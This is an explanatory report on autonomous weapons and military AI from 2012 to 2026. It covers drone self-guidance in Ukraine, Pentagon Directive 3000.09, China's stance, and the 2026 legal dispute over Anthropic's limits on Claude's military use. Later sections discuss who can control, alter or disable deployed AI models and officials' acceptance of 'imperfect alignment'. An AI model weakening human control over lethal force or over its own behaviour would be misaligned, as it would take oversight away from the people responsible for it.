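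Assurances without force behind them did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. It is harder to know whether nuclear weapons would have, because keeping them would have made Ukraine's next twenty years very different. Just after Russia took Crimea, a writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva conceded that Russia would probably have moved less hastily against a nuclear Ukraine, but doubted that a country shunned by the whole world could have maintained its arsenal that long. A commenter replied that an inexperienced government with shaky control over its warheads might have frightened Vladimir Putin more than a stable one. That seems right, but a government that might lose control of its warheads is also a danger to everyone else.

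Isolation might have been the greater danger to Ukraine in the 1990s, because the new state's economy was collapsing and it needed trade, loans and recognition. War on the Rocks argues that Ukraine lacked the political motive for a deterrent more than it lacked the technology. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2022), most outside experts do not fully support the view that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons.

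On balance, Miller's side gave the better advice for 1993, but Ukraine needed something stronger than the memorandum in return, and nobody offered it. Poland and the Baltic states, which also had no nuclear weapons, joined NATO and have not been invaded. Ukrainians can still reasonably feel cheated. In a poll in late 2014, 49.3 percent wanted nuclear weapons back, up from a previous high of 33 percent in 1994. In 1999 Ukraine gave Russia eleven of the bombers and more than 500 cruise missiles to settle gas debts, and Russia has since used the same types of bomber and missile against Ukrainian cities.

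### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

The most common attack drones in the war are small, cheap and flown by a pilot who sees through the drone's camera. The pilot's commands and the drone's video both travel by radio, and a jammer drowns out both with noise. Troops put jammers on the vehicles and trenches they want to protect, so the noise is worst as the drone gets close. Hills and buildings can also block the signal once the drone flies low. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video in the last seconds, when aiming matters most.

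Engineers in Ukraine and Russia responded by moving the last part of the job onto the drone:

1. The pilot flies the drone close enough to see a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen.
2. A small computer on the drone stores what the truck looks like and finds it again in each new frame of video.
3. The computer steers to keep the truck in its sights until the drone hits it.

After the first step, the drone needs no radio. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software can fly the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, and that pilots need only half an hour of training.

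The best-known hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in March 2025. In it, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 percent for drones that navigate by themselves. At the midpoints, an army needs on average about 7 ordinary drones per hit, or about 1.3 self-guiding ones.

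Breaking Defense (2025) and Euromaidan Press give the same figures, but both took them from Bondar, so the three sources provide only one estimate. Bondar describes the improvement as three- to four-fold, although her ranges allow anything from three and a half times to eight. She adds that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a success is not always a direct hit. She blames the low rate on poor piloting as well as jamming, so some of the gain comes from pilots needing less skill. The figures are good evidence that self-guidance helps a lot, though they give only a rough idea of how much.

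None of this requires a drone to choose its own target. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without radio. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but it lets the pilot control the drone until impact.

Armies are under pressure to let drones choose their own targets because jamming can cut off the pilot far from the target. If jamming begins five kilometres away, the pilot loses the picture before there is anything to mark. The drone can then turn back, fly to a fixed point on the map, or look for a target itself. Much of the software for finding targets already exists. Bondar reports that target recognition used to work at 300 metres and now works at about a kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. A program that can point out a tank to a pilot could also be set to attack it. Requiring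 a person to choose each target therefore puts an army at the greatest disadvantage where the jamming is worst.

### Which drones choose their own targets

By 2026 there was no serious doubt that both sides used drones that steer themselves to a target a person has picked. There is much less evidence of drones that pick their own targets.

The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 kinds of Russian equipment and had already attacked on its own, on a small scale. But Bondar said in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not deployed in Ukraine, at least not yet, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, similarly describes "task-level autonomy",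 in which software tracks targets, helps to navigate and guides the final approach. These accounts might all be true if Saker's attacks were trials.

The main claim about Russian self-guiding drones comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial American computer chip. Ukraine had examined wreckage, so its claim about the hardware deserves some trust.

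But wreckage shows only what a drone could do, not whether a person chose its last target. Saker also had a product to sell, and Ukrainian intelligence wanted tighter controls on exports to Russia. No public evidence establishes that a drone chose its own victim in any particular strike. Under the working description from Geneva, the Scout and the V2U might still count as autonomous weapons even if a pilot has picked every target so far.

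Older weapons complicate the question further. The anti-radar missiles that the United States began supplying in 2022 can home in on a radar that switches on after launch, and few people object to them. These missiles are far less likely to mistake a civilian for a target than a drone that searches a road for trucks is.

### Ukraine's democracy under attack

The war in Ukraine provides about the clearest evidence there is for the strength argument. In the parts of the country that Russia occupied, Ukrainians lost control of their laws within months. Russian forces abducted elected mayors and installed replacements, held sham referendums, and imposed Russian law, passports and schooling. Ukrainian law survived in the rest of the country because an army protected it.

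Ukrainians also lost some freedoms because of the war. Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law, which began on the day of the invasion, so the parliamentary election due in October 2023 and the presidential one due in early 2024 did not take place. The government barred most men of military age from leaving the country. It suspended eleven parties that it considered pro-Russian, including the second-largest in parliament, and the courts later banned most of them. In 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky imposed sanctions on his predecessor and rival, Petro Poroshenko, by decree and without a trial. Mearsheimer's warning about the demands of a conventional war has partly come true, most visibly in the rough methods of some conscription officers.

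Postponing an election during an invasion is not unusual. Britain put off the election due by 1940 until 1945, when voters removed Winston Churchill. Voting would also be dangerous, and millions of Ukrainians are abroad, at the front or under occupation. The sanctions on Poroshenko are harder to excuse, because they had more to do with politics than with the army's needs.

Ukraine's courts stayed open during the war, and the law forbids special wartime courts. In 2023 anti-corruption investigators arrested the head of the Supreme Court on suspicion of taking a bribe. In July 2025 parliament voted to put those investigators under the control of a prosecutor whom the president chooses. Thousands of people protested in the streets, the European Union objected, and parliament restored the investigators' independence nine days after Zelensky signed the law. That November the investigators exposed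 a kickback scheme at the state nuclear power company, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned soon afterwards.

This episode complicates Machiavelli's warning about dependence on others. Because Ukraine relied on European money, Europeans could defend Ukrainian institutions against Ukraine's own government. Boix's and Gunitsky's findings suggest that dependence on a different patron would have had a very different effect.

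Television lost more freedom than newspapers and websites did. The main channels began to share a single government-approved news broadcast, and three channels close to Poroshenko lost their places on the digital network. Newspapers and websites kept investigating the government. In January 2023 a deputy defence minister resigned after a journalist reported that the ministry was paying inflated prices for soldiers' food. Reporters Without Borders ranked Ukraine 62nd of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, up from 106th in 2022.

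Ukraine has not become a garrison state either, in Lasswell's sense of a state where specialists in violence hold the most power. In February 2024, with the enemy a few hundred kilometres from Kyiv, Zelensky dismissed the head of the armed forces, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, whom many Ukrainians trusted more than the president. Zaluzhnyi left quietly and became ambassador in London. But emergency powers can outlast an emergency, so the harder test will come when martial law ends.

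Ukraine's record of conduct in war is less good. United Nations monitors found that Ukrainian forces had tortured some Russian prisoners, though torture of Ukrainian prisoners was far more widespread. Ukraine also broke the landmine treaty.

### Why Ukraine might accept a limit

In November 2026 the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, listed Ukraine among the states at a Geneva conference that supported or would accept a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The conference ended without an agreement to negotiate one. Ukraine's position seems strange for a country whose survival depends partly on drones. LB.ua gives no reason for it, but there are several plausible ones.

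A rule that required a person to choose each target would allow most of the drones Ukraine is known to use. It would restrict the next generation of drones, in which Russia might have the advantage because it can build more of them and has less reason to worry about whom they kill. Ukraine also needs the goodwill of European governments, many of which want such a rule. Ukraine gave up very little by taking this position, since the conference made decisions by consensus and Russia was trying to obstruct it.

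A protocol would protect Ukraine only if Russia joined and obeyed it. Otherwise Ukraine would be bound by rules that did not restrain Russia, as it was with landmines. Ukraine's attempt to suspend the landmine ban is probably a better guide to what it would do with drones than its position in Geneva.

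## The United States and its own autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

No American law forbids autonomous weapons. The limits the United States accepts come mostly from Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon wrote for itself in 2012 and the Biden administration revised in 2023. The directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a person to approve every strike, though news reports sometimes say it does. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, has pointed out for years that American policy does not prohibit them.

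### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule is that a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), never defines "appropriate", but it adds practical requirements. The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary's attempts to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask the operator for instructions. Operators need training, controls they can understand and a clear way to switch the weapon off. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

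The rule does not require a person to choose the target. A commander could launch ten drones programmed to destroy any tank in a marked valley within the next hour, and could satisfy the rule without knowing whether the valley held any tanks. The commander exercises judgement in deciding to launch, which is also when Jacob Scott, the army chaplain, thinks the moral decision is made.

Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission or intended targets change substantially.

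Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general.
- Defensive weapons that fire at objects under an operator's supervision, to protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones. A ship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles belongs here.
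- Non-lethal devices that disable equipment without physical force, such as jammers.

The ten drones in the valley would need the full review. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber weapons.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials asks. A new weapon must still comply with the rule on human judgement and the law of war, but the waiver removes the step at which senior officials check that it does.

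Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but set no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers. It also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the policy's first seven years. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the reviews were secret. When campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official refused to discuss individual weapons.

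### Replicator

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She named China as the reason, saying its biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, more missiles and more people. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on the programme over two years.

By its August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon's Replicator program had delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that some were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The Pentagon moved the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

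Many of the systems Replicator bought were not autonomous weapons as the directive defines them, although the programme called them autonomous. One of the first was the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb that normally circles until its operator picks a target. The programme was mainly an attempt to buy large numbers of unmanned weapons cheaply. It is hard to blame ethical rules for its shortfall, since the known problems were cost, production and reliability.

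### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to speed up military AI. He complained that the Pentagon had been holding a "peacetime science fair" while its adversaries were in an arms race, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. The War Department lists seven main projects, including AI-powered swarms and software agents that help manage battles.

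Three instructions in the strategy affect restraint. Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. He set up a board that could waive internal requirements that delayed AI projects, though it could not waive statutes. He also gave officials 180 days to add a clause to every AI services contract that would allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of the AI.

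The last instruction affects autonomous weapons because the directive is a policy, not a law. A company that accepts the clause can object to a use that breaks the law of war, but it cannot hold the Pentagon to the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its own ban on fully autonomous weapons, and a public dispute followed.

In June President Trump went further with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered agencies to ensure that no supplier could, without the government's approval, disable or substantially alter an AI system the military relied on. It also ordered them to end contracts, as far as the law allowed, with companies that repeatedly violated the policy. Crowell & Moring (2026), an American law firm, reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

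### Has the directive changed?

The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force.

This is less certain than it sounds, because the Pentagon does not always announce such changes. In April it revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage suggesting that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike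 targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which the directive would not prevent the Pentagon from changing.

A law from December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. If officials obeyed the law, the committees would learn even of a change that was kept secret from the public.

Trump's order leaves it unclear whether the update will loosen the rules. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but does not include the phrase about human judgement. The administration's other decisions suggest looser rules, but a new version could keep that phrase and only make the review faster.

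### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, which would bring drones and robots into every part of the armed forces. The United States has eleven combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or field, and it created the last one, for space, in 2019. As Brandi Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the new command would also have "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment as the army or navy does. It is supposed to let the troops who fly drones work directly with the engineers who build them, and to create careers for specialists in unmanned weapons.

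The command does not exist yet. Hegseth set a target date of 1 October 2027 and gave the preparations to a team called Project Agincourt. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the team's leaders told the rest of the Pentagon on 30 November to expect a nominee for commander by 7 January. They described the command's mission as building affordable unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon cost.

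The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, about 240 times the 2026 figure of $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). But most of the money would apparently have to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. As of mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), the administration wanted $350 billion for defence in that bill. The House had proposed $60 billion, largely for munitions and current wars, and the Senate had not acted.

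Congress therefore restrained the programme more in 2026 than the directive did, which broadly fits Friedberg's account of the Cold War. But Congress was arguing over money, and a richer government might have met no resistance. The November memo also included a fallback if Congress refused the new powers: the defence secretary could delegate the authorities he already had.

### What China builds and what it says

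China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so most of what outsiders know comes from its plans, its purchases and its statements abroad. The government's 2017 AI development plan called for AI to support military command, war games and equipment. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent warfare" and warned that China's armed forces still lagged far behind the world's best. At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

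*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, identified 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would need repair. The study estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. These figures predate the recent AI boom and leave out secret contracts. In September 2025, a parade in Beijing included unmanned combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade showed that the hardware exists, but not whether the software can choose targets or how well any of it works.

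China's stated position sounds stricter than the American one, but the ban it supports would cover only weapons that few armies would want. In April 2018 China told the United Nations talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper that year defined such weapons by five features, including having no human involvement at any stage of an attack, being impossible to stop once started, and learning to exceed what people expected of them. The ten drones in the valley would fall outside this definition if someone could switch them off after launch.

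A 2022 Chinese working paper kept the same approach, dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have these features, and acceptable ones, which people can always suspend. China has also called for human control over military AI, and in 2021 it urged states not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage.

The United States and China may differ more in what they publish about autonomous weapons than in what they would allow. The United States openly reserves the right to build these weapons and explains how it will review them, so outsiders can at least compare its behaviour with its own rule. China supports a ban that would affect almost no weapons, and it does not explain its own reviews.

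### How far China explains American decisions

If the United States is arming with AI because China is, we would expect American officials to have cited China when they made those decisions. The table lists the reasons they gave.

| Decision | Rival cited | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Directive revised, January 2023 | None by name, only a changed security environment | New technology, a reorganised Pentagon |
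| Replicator, August 2023 | China | The need to buy new weapons faster |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | "Adversaries" | A risk-averse Pentagon |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | "Adversaries" | The speed of future war |
| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | "Competitors" | Bureaucracy, dependence on single suppliers |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | None prominently | Ukraine, cost, slow purchasing |

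Only Replicator clearly names China. That understates China's importance, because American officials often write "competitors" and are understood to mean China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the June memorandum as part of a wider effort to keep America's technological lead over China.

But the domestic reasons are substantial too. The United States has long bought some of the world's most expensive weapons, and officials increasingly think it cannot afford to continue, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the same article. Hegseth's main lesson from that war was that an army needs a system for adapting quickly more than it needs any one drone. In January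 he had blamed a risk-averse Pentagon culture for slowing innovation, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*.

If China stopped developing military AI, the case for cheap drones would hardly change, since Russia and Iran also use them. The case for weapons that choose their own targets would weaken more, because it depends on an enemy that can jam American radio links across a large area and fight at great speed, and China is the most likely such enemy. A race with China therefore explains American interest in autonomy better than it explains American spending on drones, which receive most of the money.

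Recruiting shortfalls are a weaker explanation for the Pentagon's interest in drones. The US Army missed its recruiting goal by about 15,000 people in 2022, which might have made machines attractive when Hicks planned Replicator. But the Army met its 2025 goal months early, and the Pentagon's interest in drones kept growing.

Industry's influence on the decision is harder to judge. Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which sold drones to Replicator, was a special guest at Hegseth's speech in September. Hegseth named him and Elon Musk among the directors of a project to imagine future warfare. This kind of closeness worried Eisenhower, but it doesn't show that companies caused the decision, since a government persuaded by Ukraine would also want advice from drone makers.

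In its 2019 white paper, China accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority through new technology. By then the United States had spent several years promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use autonomy and other technologies against Chinese and Russian forces. Each government could therefore cite the other's plans as a reason for its own, as the security dilemma predicts.

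Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have slowed its work on autonomous weapons because the other did. Replicator's failure to meet its target is a poor test of whether China would slow down in response, because the United States was trying to go faster and Chinese officials had no reason to read the delay as restraint. The closest the two countries have come to mutual restraint is a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that rule in 2022, and neither country is known to have given up a weapon because of the agreement.

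### How much a self-made rule restrains

Defenders of the directive can argue that flexible rules are the responsible way for a threatened power to restrain itself. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a drone hunting vehicles near a town could wait for an operator, so a single rule for both would either endanger the ship or fail to restrain the drone. The directive lets officials ask for more human involvement where a mistake would be worse. It also does not depend on China's cooperation, and its core has survived four administrations. Because the directive is public, journalists and members of Congress can challenge the Pentagon over departures from it.

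The testing requirements are probably the most valuable part. An army already has reasons to avoid weapons that attack the wrong target, but a commander in a hurry may forget them, and a rule requiring realistic tests can prevent a disaster. Such a rule might do more good than a ban that the military would abandon in its first difficult war.

The objection to the directive is that the people who want the weapon also decide how much human judgement is appropriate for it. They can waive the review, interpret the rule and replace it. The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive but does not need its approval. The directive also does poorly on Patell and Guest's test for signals, because the Pentagon loses very little by breaking a promise it can rewrite, and a rival has little reason to trust such a promise.

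Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon follows its softer rules unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials who answered said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps staff apply those principles had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed.

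Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo that the auditors do not treat as binding, while the directive is binding inside the Pentagon. But the directive requires AI weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and relies on experts to judge whether they are. If only three people are available to advise the whole department on responsible AI, a thorough review of every new weapon seems unlikely.

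The Pentagon is also speeding up its legal reviews of weapons. On 28 September Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order did not change the rules on using these weapons. The deadline may be sensible for a device that shoots down drones over an American base, but it would be much harder to defend for a drone that hunts vehicles among civilians.

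The directive looks much stronger as a safety rule than as a restraint. There is no publicly known case in which it made the American military give up an autonomous weapon it wanted. Officials may have dropped some ideas early because they expected the review to reject them, and there would be no public record of those cases. But there has not yet been an obvious test, in which reviewers refuse a working weapon that commanders want.

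Congress could make the rules harder to set aside by passing them into law, since a future defence secretary could not cancel a law with a memo. The bill on human authority over autonomous weapons proposes this for lethal strikes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a separate step in the Senate that summer, though a panel's approval does not make a law. Legislation would also not prove to China that American drones wait for human approval before they strike.

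## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Some limits on American military AI come from the companies that make it. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government tried to remove the company from all federal and defence work. Both sides wanted the United States to arm itself with AI, but they disagreed about who should decide what the AI may do.

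### Amodei and Karp on arming democracies

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies build advanced AI quickly, secure its supply chain, and slow rivals by denying them chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain.

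This goes well beyond the strength argument, which requires only enough strength to prevent coercion. It also gives rivals the kind of early warning that worries Katzke and Futerman. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wants democracies to arm, but within the limits meant to keep them unlike their rivals.

Alex Karp is less interested in limits. He runs Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and he wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025) with a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska. They argue that Silicon Valley grew out of government-funded military research, but that its best engineers turned to advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. In their view, free societies need hard power as well as moral appeal, and in this century software will supply that power. They conclude that engineers owe their skills to the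 country that made their success possible, and should equip the soldiers it sends to fight even while citizens argue, as they should, about whether the war is right.

Karp's argument is much like the free-rider objection to Costa Rica, applied to a profession. An engineer who refuses all military work is still protected by an army that other people equip. But the argument supports only a general duty to help with defence, which an engineer could fulfil by working on radar or supply planning instead of autonomous weapons. Karp profits when governments accept his argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

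Anthropic largely met Karp's standard. According to the National Law Review, it was the first company to put a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, on the government's classified networks.

### Doubts about AI for democracy

An article on the legal website Just Security, written soon after the Pentagon announced Replicator, attacks the view that democracies need military AI to survive. Many investors held that view by then, and one said that "democracy demands a sword". The article identifies three assumptions behind this view.

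The first assumption is that AI wins wars, and the article says companies have offered little proof of this. Karp had suggested that software was giving Ukraine an edge, but Palantir published no supporting figures. The article also questions whether only AI can defeat AI. An army might do better to destroy the networks that carry its enemy's data, camouflage its vehicles, or use tactics that the enemy's software was not trained on. Russia's best defence against Ukrainian drones, for example, was jamming.

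The war has since weakened this example, because engineers responded to jamming by giving drones more autonomy. The article also predicted that large language models would be useful mainly for finding and summarising intelligence. By 2026 the Pentagon valued Claude, a large language model, enough to threaten to use the law to take it. That is good evidence that the technology is useful, but not that it determines who wins wars.

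The second assumption is that AI will make war more humane. The article objects that making AI predictable removes some of the advantage that was supposed to justify it, a trade-off its opponents seldom mention. Software that must consult a person on every decision cannot work at machine speed, and a pilot has less control over ten drones than over one. This objection has held up better, though a democracy might reasonably accept a slower weapon that it can trust.

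The last assumption is that a democracy can easily manage the danger AI poses to it. Testing, public debate and legislation are slow, and an arms race pressures governments to skip them. Just Security concludes that a democracy cannot defend itself against illiberal states by becoming illiberal. Amodei would agree, but he thinks a few firm limits could stop a democracy from becoming illiberal. Just Security is much less confident that governments in a hurry will keep those limits.

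### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

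The Pentagon found other suppliers, including Palantir, and Maven grew into a much larger system that helps commanders find targets. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Google's withdrawal probably delayed the Pentagon's project somewhat, but did not stop it. The promise lasted less than seven years. It had the same weakness as the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, because its author could revoke it.

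### Two limits in a $200 million contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails, contracts and sworn statements. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements of the same size that summer.

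The military's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The armed forces could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare" remained throughout, but Anthropic could not enforce them because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

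In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made "all lawful uses" clauses compulsory.

Amodei refused autonomous warfare mainly because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be very grave. He told Michael that he was drawing on his knowledge of how the models fail, not second-guessing the military's expertise. His objection to mass surveillance was partly legal. AI makes it possible to watch people in ways that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to obey existing law would permit too much. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding values.

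A better model could remove the reliability objection, and testing could show when it had. The objection to surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law, however good the model became. Anthropic was therefore mostly saying "not yet" on weapons, so the two sides disagreed less on that issue than either's public statements suggested.

One incident made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another military supplier, had questioned how the armed forces had used Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The judgment does not name the operation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* repeats a report that Claude had been used in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

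### The break in February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

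If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

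Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026).

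Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile and warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts. It filed a five-count complaint in San Francisco, whose central claim was that the government had punished the company for its opinions. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) summarises the complaint. Anthropic also petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

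The first rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

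Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. She held that the law covers secret tampering, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government had no evidence that the company planned sabotage, and by then had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress why milder measures would not work, as the law requires. The government conceded that no law allowed him to order defence contractors to boycott Anthropic.

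The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The law in its case, section 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the opinion's statement that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and on this reading the training is itself manipulation.

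Suppose a company trains a translation program to refuse to translate threats against prisoners, and tells its customers. The company is not an adversary and has hidden nothing, so section 3252 would not apply. Under the majority's reading, section 4713 might apply if the Pentagon thought the refusals endangered its operations, because the company has shaped what the program will do.

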